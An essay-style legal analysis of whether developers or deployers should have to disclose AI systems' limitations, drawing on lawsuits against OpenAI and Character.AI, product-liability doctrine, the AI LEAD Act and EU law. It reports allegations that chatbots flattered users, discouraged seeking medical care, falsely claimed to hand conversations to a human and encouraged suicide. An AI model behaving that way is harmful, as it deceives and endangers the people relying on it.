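# Whether the Law Should Require Accurate Disclosure of an AI System's Limitations

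## What a duty to disclose limitations would cover

A duty to disclose limitations would require someone to state accurately what an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot do reliably. A limitation is a kind of task or condition in which the system fails often enough to matter to someone relying on it. For example, a chatbot may usually recognise a cold but often miss a heart attack, and a legal research tool may invent citations when it finds none. It is unsettled whether US law already imposes such a duty on the companies behind chatbots. Courts have let some claims about missing warnings go forward, but as of early 2026, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, they had not adopted a general theory of what those companies owe their users.

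### Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. Winters says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care before a pulmonary embolism (a blockage of the lung's arteries, usually by a blood clot) that nearly killed him. The account that follows is his lawyers', from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

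Winters began using the GPT-4o model in June 2024, at first for geography, politics and Bible study. Over the following months, his questions about his health became more personal. When dizzy spells forced him to leave the pulpit in June 2025, the chatbot attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heartbeat and blood pressure, and produced a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner. He later asked about a tenderness in his groin, which the chatbot described as "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he was in intensive care with clots in both lungs, which his doctors blamed on immobility.

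CBS News, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), reported OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. No court appears to have ruled on Winters's claims yet. His case has joined a group of suits over GPT-4o. California's Judicial Council brought those suits together before one San Francisco court because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that families in related suits were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

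### False claims, known limits and doubtful answers

Winters's lawyers bring eight claims, and they fault OpenAI's disclosure in three different ways. One concerns false statements. They allege that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe and promoted its safety features while knowing that those features routinely failed. They also allege that the chatbot presented medical advice in a way likely to make a reasonable person think it was qualified to give it. A duty not to make false claims is the narrowest the law could impose, and a company can largely meet it by saying less, for example by leaving medicine out of its advertising.

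A duty to volunteer known limits goes further, because a company can breach it by staying silent. The relevant legal claim is failure to warn, which alleges that missing or inadequate warnings or instructions caused harm. As the lawyers state California's rule, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were known, or knowable from the science of the time, when it made and distributed the product. GPT-4o did carry a label: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The label is true, so it would not violate a rule against false claims. The objection is that it is too small and too general. The lawyers argue that a prudent company would have restricted the model's use for medical advice, prominently disclosed its inaccuracy in that field and the risks of acting on its errors, and warned users not to substitute it for a professional. Even these measures would not tell users which symptoms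 the model misjudges or how often.

How much OpenAI knew is harder to establish. The lawyers point to the system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI's published report on the model's tests, abilities and known problems. There OpenAI acknowledged that more research was needed on emotional overreliance and on the model's effects in health and medicine. This shows that OpenAI knew the risk needed study, but not that it knew a failure rate. As an example of a measured limitation, the lawyers cite a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product. Researchers ran 60 case descriptions written by clinicians under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses, and the product missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. A warning could report such a finding in one sentence. But this finding came too late to inform any warning to Winters in 2025, and it concerned a different product.

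Between January and July 2025, according to the complaint, Winters repeatedly questioned whether ChatGPT was certain that he did not need professional care. A label at the foot of the screen could not help, since it reads the same whether the answer above it is sound or dangerous. He wanted a sign of doubt about a particular answer, which is different from a routine disclaimer. In October 2024 a reply about numbness in his thigh included advice to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 a reply about a prostate test did not, and the lawyers include a graph to show that these reminders disappeared as his use grew. Restoring them would have repeated a general warning at a useful moment, but a developer can attach "see a doctor" to every medical answer without knowing which ones are wrong. To be informative, a flag of doubt has to appear only on some answers.

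These duties also require different amounts of knowledge. To avoid false claims, a company needs to know whether its evidence supports its marketing. To volunteer limits, it must know where the model tends to fail, which takes testing. Flagging doubtful answers requires a system that can detect its probable errors as it makes them, and it is an open question how well anyone can build one.

### Who would owe the duty

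The developer is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer is the business, hospital or professional that uses the model to serve others. A hospital that installs a triage chatbot is a deployer, and a doctor there who reads the chatbot's output before advising a patient is a professional user. A professional who practices alone may be both. OpenAI offered ChatGPT directly to the public, so in Winters's case it was both developer and deployer, and no professional read the model's output before the patient did.

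When a professional stands between an AI system and the person relying on it, responsibility could shift to the professional. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care* (2026), warns its clients that Winters's theories could expose hospitals and clinicians who use AI tools to liability. It advises them to tell patients that they are using AI, what the limits of AI-generated information are, and that the AI is not a licensed provider. It also sees a risk of negligence claims against clinicians who approve AI assessments without exercising their own judgment. These are the firm's predictions, which courts have yet to confirm. Under the older learned-intermediary rule, a drug maker similarly meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber instead of the patient.

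The remaining candidate is the system itself, since the chatbot produces the misleading sentence. Present law does not impose such a duty, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot own property, be sued or pay damages. Winters's lawyers attribute diagnoses, prescriptions and sermons to ChatGPT for dozens of pages, but the defendants they name are OpenAI's corporate entities, Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

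A California statute that they invoke shows how a legislature can still regulate a machine's words. The state restricts the use of terms that imply a healthcare licence, and section 4999.9 of its Business and Professions Code extends those restrictions to terms in the "advertising or functionality" of an AI system. Whoever "develops or deploys" the system is liable, so a person or company can be held responsible for a violation in the chatbot's own output. (The section took effect in January 2026, more than five months after Winters's embolism, which may limit its use to him.) Proposals to bind a system's own statements would work the same way, by requiring a developer or deployer to build a system whose statements meet some standard.

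### What a claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. To win in negligence, the most common tort, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would, and that the breach caused real harm.

Harm is the easiest of these for Winters to prove, since he spent time in critical care and says he lost his career and home. Causation looks much harder. His lawyers argue that adequate warnings would have made him sceptical of the chatbot's advice, but they also say that people in his church were already urging him to go to the hospital, and he stayed at home. OpenAI could reply that a printed warning would have been no more effective than his friends' advice. The lawyers answer that the chatbot undermined that advice, praising his decision as "incredibly brave",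 and that a proper warning would have kept him from coming to rely on the chatbot. An ambulance crew examined him after the episode in the pulpit and judged his condition stable, which does not help either side.

US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, even when built exactly as planned. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings, which can make an otherwise acceptable product defective. The manufacturing category hardly applies to a chatbot that serves the same model to millions of people. Winters pleads design and warning defects, each in both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

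All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida left that question open but allowed design and warning claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot. According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

### Confidence and error

Flagging doubtful answers depends on how well a system's confidence tracks its success, and researchers distinguish several properties of that relationship. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability of being right, about 70% of them are. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks a model will get right from those it will get wrong. One common measure of discrimination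 is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

Suppose that three models each attempt ten tasks, attach a probability to every answer, and get seven right.

| Model | Stated probabilities | Average stated | Actual success | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
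|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | 70% | 70% | None | 0.5 |
| B | 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, of which two are right | 70% | 70% | None | 0.86 |
| C | 90% on the seven right answers; 80% on the three wrong ones | 87% | 70% | 17 points | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user find the errors. Anyone who needs to catch all three must check all ten answers. Model B is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but its user can find all three errors by checking only the five answers marked 40%. Model C is overconfident, and a user who takes 80% at face value will trust three wrong answers. But it ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, so a developer who knew that its figures were too high could correct them and have an excellent warning system.

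Model A's developer could accurately disclose a known limit by publishing the sentence "this model gets three in ten of these tasks wrong". But no flag that accurately reflected the model's confidence could identify which three. A law that required such a flag would require something Model A cannot supply, and a developer might comply by flagging every answer.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about who should be told. Users are the people at risk, but they may be frightened, ill or unable to judge a warning. A doctor or a business is better placed to act on one, but people like Winters consult a chatbot on their own. A regulator could instead prescribe a statement for everyone, though it would have to fix the content in advance for products that change every few months.

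People also dispute whether anyone knows an AI system's limits well enough to state them. The model's own confidence is part of the problem, but some failures arise from the interaction between the model and its user. ArentFox Schiff cites a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute, with more than 1,200 participants, in which chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied the full clinical details. People using chatbots for such cases chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them. A developer that tested only with complete descriptions would have published an accurate and reassuring figure that was a poor guide to how patients would fare with the chatbot.

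It is also unclear whether warnings help people. They cost almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries, according to H2O's *Products Liability*, an open legal casebook. The casebook also notes that too many warnings can numb or confuse the people who use a product. A physician writing about the Winters case in Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?* (2026) expects warnings from medical chatbots to have this effect, because doctors have already learned to click past the constant alerts in electronic patient records. The physician also worries that patients might do the opposite, taking every alert seriously and crowding emergency departments with complaints that don't need emergency care. Both are one doctor's predictions, and the case for a duty to warn depends a good deal on which of them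 the evidence supports.

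## The case for a developer's duty to warn users

A developer can run a model on thousands of test questions and count the errors, while a user sees one answer at a time, usually on a subject they know little about. Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot gives the wrong dose for one in eight questions about medicine for small children. A parent who asks such a question has no way to learn that figure. The argument for a duty to warn is that the developer should have to tell users the error rate, because nobody else has it and adding a sentence to the screen takes almost no effort.

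The parent also gets no visible warning of the failure, as a driver might from a worn tyre, because a wrong dose reads as fluently as a right one. Experience can mislead too, since after seven good answers the parent has reason to trust the eighth, even if it is wrong.

Warning claims have another advantage for people harmed by an AI system. To prove a design defect, a claimant often has to show that the maker could reasonably have built a safer version. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that this may be hard with a language model, because nobody programs a particular output. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model "occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate". But a developer can warn users of an error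 rate without explaining it, just as drug makers warn of side effects whose mechanism no one understands. A parent who knows about a fault can phone a pharmacist instead of relying on the system, even if nobody can fix the fault.

### The rule and its limits

The best-known American statement of the rule is section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under this section, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and their omission makes the product not reasonably safe. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement in 1998. It binds courts only in states that have adopted it, and Florida, for example, still uses an older version.

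In the dosing example, the risk is foreseeable because the developer has measured it. A reasonable warning, such as a notice beside the answer that the chatbot often gets children's doses wrong, could have reduced it. Deciding whether the omission makes the chatbot "not reasonably safe" means weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burdens of the warning, including the attention it would draw away from other warnings. Lawyers often file such claims under strict liability, but the test is close to the one for negligence because it depends on what a reasonable company would have told people.

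The claimant must also show that the missing warning caused harm to a person or to property. A parent whose child fell ill could meet that requirement. Someone who paid a tax penalty after a bad answer about deductions generally could not, because product liability law leaves purely financial loss to other kinds of claim. This rule excludes many chatbot errors, including most invented legal citations.

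Limiting the duty to foreseeable risks protects developers from liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered. A company that never tests its model on children's doses has no error rate to disclose, but under the Restatement's commentary it is still answerable for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. It is harder to decide how much testing is reasonable for a system that people can ask about anything.

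A seller also has no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or generally known, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. OpenAI could argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, and the argument gets stronger as more people see those mistakes. But a user can know that a chatbot sometimes errs without knowing where. Drivers know that cars crash, and they would still want to be told that a particular model's brakes fail in the rain. The Restatement's commentary leaves the question to the jury if reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger was obvious.

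### Warnings after release

Section 2(c) covers the product as it was when the seller sold or distributed it. Section 10 adds a duty to warn after that, which some states do not recognise. This duty applies if the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of a warning. The seller must also be able to identify the people in danger, have reason to think they are unaware of the risk, and be able to reach them with a warning they can act on.

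A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can meet the practical conditions of section 10 more easily than almost any manufacturer, because it can put a notice on the next screen each user opens. A company that sold tractors twenty years ago may not know who owns them now. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is closer to the tractor company, because it may not know who is running the model.

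What counts as the time of sale is less clear. In late April 2025, while Winters was using GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly more flattering and withdrew it within days. If every update is a new distribution, section 2(c) applies to each one, and the developer must warn of every risk it has learned of or should have learned of by then. If an update is only maintenance of a product already sold, only the section 10 duty applies, and the developer can stay silent about any risk that is not "substantial". The drafters had little reason to choose between these readings in 1998.

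Weekly updates cause practical problems under either reading. An update may fix a limitation the developer warned about, making the warning false, or introduce one that no warning covers. A claimant may also struggle to prove which version of the model gave the harmful answer. A court could treat a hosted model as newly supplied each time someone opens it, which would fit the way the service works. The developer would then have to review its warnings with every release.

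### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", National Law Review reports. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products.

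*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* is an awkward precedent for anyone harmed by an AI system's wrong answer. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It also declined to require a warning that the book might be wrong, because the publisher would have had to check the facts to know what to warn about. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

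A chatbot that answers a dosing question resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. But the reason for sparing the publisher, which printed what someone else had written, fits a developer poorly, because a developer builds the system that produces the words. Large developers also already test their systems' accuracy.

Courts have divided over social media in a similar way. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge rejected product liability claims against several platforms but let a negligence claim proceed. A month later, a federal judge handling related cases asked instead whether each disputed feature resembled a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. So a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would hurt people suing OpenAI but would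 not necessarily end their cases.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading decision on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025, the court refused to dismiss most of her claims. It held that the app was a product insofar as her claims arose from its design, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, and not from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This holding does not necessarily apply to every chatbot.

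The company argued that the warning claim failed because Garcia did not allege that she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. The court agreed that a claimant who ignores a label, or who already knows the danger, cannot blame the harm on a missing warning. But it found no authority requiring a claimant to plead a history of obeying warnings. Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers was enough at that stage. The court also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped to integrate it. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could be liable for a model inside another company's app.

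*Garcia* is a weaker precedent than its publicity might suggest. The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. It denied permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks such early victories may give claimants false hope. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the judge's "cursory analysis" of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, a question she left open.

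The line between design and content is also much harder to draw for a wrong dose than for a missing age check, because the dose is part of what the chatbot told the parent. The parent's lawyers would have to argue that the app itself is defective because it presents unreliable answers the same way as reliable ones, without telling the user which are which. That is a reasonable way to describe a missing warning, but the court in *Garcia* did not test that argument.

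### Raine, Shamblin and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes failure-to-warn claims in both strict liability and negligence. The Raines allege that OpenAI did not adequately warn teenagers and parents about psychological dependency and harmful outputs, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025, brought a similar suit that November. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists failure to warn among their claims, along with an allegation that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide through the chatbot's design.

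These claims are mainly about what long, intimate use of a chatbot does to a vulnerable person, who can become dependent on it even if every fact it supplies is correct. A claim about concealed unreliability is that the developer kept quiet about a kind of task the system often got wrong. The two kinds of claim call for different warnings and different proof. The Raines' theory suggests a warning to parents about prolonged emotional use, whereas the parent in the dosing example needed to hear about an error rate. The proof differs because a developer could know a great deal about its model's accuracy and little about its effects on lonely teenagers.

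Some allegations belong to both groups. McGuireWoods reports that the Shamblins allege ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human when it could not do so. If that is true, the chatbot misstated its abilities when an accurate statement mattered most. In August 2025, as the Raines were filing their suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That is a limitation in the ordinary sense, and a parent could have used the information earlier.

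The 2026 rulings in these cases have been procedural. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of the suits, including Raine and Shamblin, and put challenges to the pleadings on hold in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 13 April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. Seeborg doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The claims in *Lyons* include strict liability for failure to warn, Courthouse News reports, but Seeborg did not rule on their merits.

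Most of the newer suits follow the same pattern. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed three more, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. Eight state attorneys general sued that same week, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of their accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University involves a different kind of warning. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

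Winters's suit is closer to a claim about unreliability, and so is another from October 2026, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. Yet according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, their central allegation is that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence, which would be wrong even if its advice were usually good. A win for the Raines could establish that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI owed its users warnings, but it would not establish how bad a model must be at a task before the developer has to disclose the weakness.

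### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle some of these disputes by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asked why a parent who can sue the maker of a defective toy car should not be able to sue over AI.

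The warning provisions in section 101(c) of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) closely follow section 2(c) of the Restatement. A claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn of "open and obvious" risks, though courts would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. A developer that broke a product safety law would automatically count as having given inadequate warnings of the dangers that law addresses, but complying with the law would not rule out liability. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably, so a developer could not avoid the duty to warn by adding such a waiver.

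The bill handles updates poorly. It measures a developer's knowledge at the time the product "left the developer's control", and a model on the developer's own servers arguably never leaves it. A court could decide that the duty continues for as long as the service runs, or it could use the release date. The bill has no counterpart to section 10 to settle the question. The bill is also very broad. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system so widely that a simple statistical tool for making recommendations would qualify.

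Critics have focused on timing. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises concerns about fairness and due process. The objection is especially strong for warnings, since a company cannot go back and add one. But the bill requires warnings only of risks that the developer could have foreseen at the time, which weakens the objection.

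PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. At a Senate hearing on AI agents that hack other systems, Hawley again called such agents "a product" and promised a separate bill on reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the same hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. Under full strict liability, a developer would pay for some harms whether or not it had warned of them, so disputes over a label's wording would matter less.

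### The European Union's directive

European law has gone further on the status of software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, includes software in its definition of a product, and its explanatory recitals extend this to software that people use over the internet, so OpenAI would gain nothing in Europe by calling ChatGPT a service. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A model already on the market by then remains under the 1985 directive until its maker substantially modifies it, at which point the new rules treat it as a new product.

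The directive has no separate category for warning defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and how the maker presents it, including its labelling and instructions. A missing warning can therefore contribute to a finding of defect. But a warning does not cure a product that is otherwise defective, and under the recitals a maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The Restatement's commentary likewise does not let a seller substitute a warning for a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted.

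The directive also handles updates more sensibly than the Restatement or the AI LEAD Act. If a maker keeps control of a product after release, for example by supplying updates, a court judges the product's safety as of when that control ended. A developer that runs its own model would therefore find it hard to argue that its responsibility ended at launch.

The EU's new product liability directive does not resolve the problem of the mushroom encyclopedia, because its recitals state that information is not a product and give the contents of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view under the old directive in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who followed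 the advice suffered a toxic reaction. If a chatbot gave the same advice, national courts would have to decide whether to treat it as software, which the new directive covers, or as information, which it excludes.

### Too many uses to list

The most practical objection to a duty to warn is that a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. A drug maker can study a medicine for a few conditions and print the results, but a chatbot's users ask about subjects as different as rashes, tenancy law and knitting patterns. A list of everything it might get wrong would be endless. The obvious way to shorten it is to give a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, which OpenAI already does.

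Section 2(c) covers only foreseeable risks that a reasonable warning would reduce, so it does not require such a list, and harmless uses need little warning. Suppose again that a chatbot gets one in eight children's doses wrong. If it answers a million such questions a month, it gives 125,000 wrong doses. The same error rate on crossword clues would not justify a warning. A company that hosts its own model can find out which subjects people ask about most, and can tell without special research where a wrong answer could injure someone. OpenAI, for example, launched a product called ChatGPT Health, so it could not plausibly say that it did not foresee medical questions.

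This answer works for a short list of common and dangerous tasks, but less well for failures that appear only in unusual combinations, or only when a real patient describes the symptoms badly. If courts punished every omission, developers would add warnings until the important ones were hard to find. Limiting the duty to serious risks that a developer has measured, or could have found with reasonable testing, would avoid most of that excess. It would still miss some people, such as a parent asking about a drug for a rare metabolic disorder, whose question may fall outside every category the developer tested. The most useful disclosure for that parent would be that the developer has not tested the chatbot on such questions.

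## The case for warning the professional or business that deploys the model

A hospital that installs a chatbot puts it to far fewer uses than the public does. The hospital knows whether its doctors treat infants, which drugs they order and who checks the orders. If the developer warns it that the model gets one in eight children's doses wrong, it can switch off dosing on the children's ward or have a pharmacist check every suggested dose. A parent with the same information can do little more than phone someone to check the dose. This is the argument for letting a developer meet its duty to warn by warning the deployer, just as American courts have long let drug makers meet theirs by warning doctors.

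### The learned-intermediary rule

In 1948, a New York judge applied what became the learned-intermediary rule. The name comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a drug maker. Maxine Cornish took Sterling's drug Aralen, which doctors used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. A British medical journal had described this side effect in October 1959, within a year of her first dose. In 1960, Sterling added it to the "product card" that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but the company did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

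The jury could have found from the testimony that doctors did not regularly look at product cards. Sterling also argued that Cornish's own doctors had been negligent for not keeping up with the medical literature. The Eighth Circuit answered that if Sterling had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable whatever the doctors had done. So a maker must do more than put the information where a professional could find it. A developer that mentions a dosing problem deep in a system card has done roughly what Sterling did with its product card. A direct message to every hospital using the model would be closer to the 1963 letter.

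Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the classic reasons for the rule in the Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently. The doctor knows the drug and the patient, and can weigh the benefits against the dangers for that person. Other courts have added that patients rely on their doctor's judgment, that makers have no easy way to reach patients, and that a warning from the maker might undermine what the doctor tells them.

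Under section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a maker must give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce them. It must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quotes the rule in full in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999).

Once the maker has warned the doctor, the doctor owes the patient a separate duty. In New Jersey, for example, a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would think significant when deciding on treatment. If the doctor fails to do this, the patient's claim against the doctor is for malpractice or lack of informed consent, not product liability.

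A patient who sues the maker over an inadequate warning has usually had to prove that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. That is hard if the doctor testifies that they already knew the risk. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy machine, the California Supreme Court held that patients can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

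### When the maker must still warn the patient

The patient in *Reyes* was Anita Reyes, an eight-month-old girl. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave her two drops of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine, which contained live virus. About two weeks later she fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had put a warning in every package, and the nurse had read it. But the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to families, and no doctor was present.

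Wyeth lost even though a health professional had read its warning. The Fifth Circuit held that the rule protects a maker only if someone makes an individual medical judgment about the patient, and nobody had done so for Anita. Without that judgment, the maker must warn the recipient directly or require its buyer to do so. The court followed the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), which concerned a man who contracted polio after a mass vaccination. The court in *Reyes* also presumed that Anita's parents would have acted on a warning unless Wyeth could show otherwise, which lawyers call the heeding presumption.

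Wyeth said it had not known how the clinic worked, but the court presumed that a drug maker knows how its industry distributes its products. Wyeth's own expert had testified that everyone in the industry knew most people got the vaccine from mass programmes or county clinics. An AI developer would find it even harder to claim ignorance, because it signs a contract with each large customer and, if it hosts the model, can often see what the customer is doing with it. If a hospital forwards a chatbot's answers to patients with no clinician reading them, the developer has reason to know that there is no intermediary.

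Some courts have also made an exception for products that patients choose themselves. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts required makers of contraceptive pills to warn users directly, partly because women usually choose the pill themselves and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year.

*Perez* extended this thinking to advertising. Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the upper arm, and from 1991 it advertised Norplant to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. The women who sued said that the advertisements praised Norplant's convenience and left out the pain and scarring that could follow its removal. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a maker that advertises a drug to consumers can be liable to them if its advertising does not adequately warn of the dangers. Drug makers had spent $1.3 billion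 on such advertising in 1998, so they could hardly argue that they could not reach patients. The court also could not assume that doctors were passing warnings on, because in a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only a third said that their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking.

Other courts have mostly declined to follow New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, used the ordinary rule for Norplant the same year, and in 2022 Washington's highest court refused to make an exception for advertising. Still, the reasoning in *Perez* fits a company that promotes a health chatbot to the public better than it fits most drug makers, because people don't need a prescription to use the chatbot.

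West Virginia's Supreme Court of Appeals went further and rejected the whole rule in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007). Nancy Gellner had died suddenly on the third day after she began taking Propulsid. Her doctor had prescribed it and given her samples from the maker's representatives. The court found the usual justifications for the rule "largely outdated and unpersuasive" in an age of drug advertising and internet research, and held that drug makers have the same duty to warn consumers as other manufacturers.

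In a concurrence, Justice Maynard imagined a small-town doctor who prescribes a heavily advertised drug that injures a patient. Maynard wrote that the learned-intermediary rule would remove the manufacturer from the lawsuit and leave the doctor in it. As *Cornish* shows, the rule protects the manufacturer only if it warned the doctor adequately. But a small clinic that buys an AI tool could face the same problem, because the developer's warning may leave the clinic as the only party a patient can sue.

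West Virginia's legislature reversed *Karl* in 2016. Its statute, *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, requires a claimant to prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers. The statute has no equivalent of the Restatement's clause about warning patients, but it leaves courts room to develop the rule. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug and device makers, counts 40 American jurisdictions where the highest court or a statute has adopted the rule, and finds some precedent for it in all 50 states. A developer could therefore expect most judges to know the rule and be sympathetic to it.

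### Rules from outside medicine

Section 6(d) applies only to prescription drugs and devices. Some diagnostic AI tools are prescription devices, but a general model that summarises records or drafts contracts is not. Its developer would have to rely on related rules, which courts worked out mainly in cases about industrial products.

Under the sophisticated-user rule, a maker need not warn people of dangers they should already know from their trade. California adopted the rule in 2008 in a case about a trained air-conditioning technician who inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot, a danger known in the trade. Lawyers should know by now that chatbots sometimes invent citations, so a developer might not have to warn a law firm about it. But a lawyer would not learn from legal training that a particular model tends to overlook the exceptions in a long lease, so the rule would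 not excuse the developer from warning about that.

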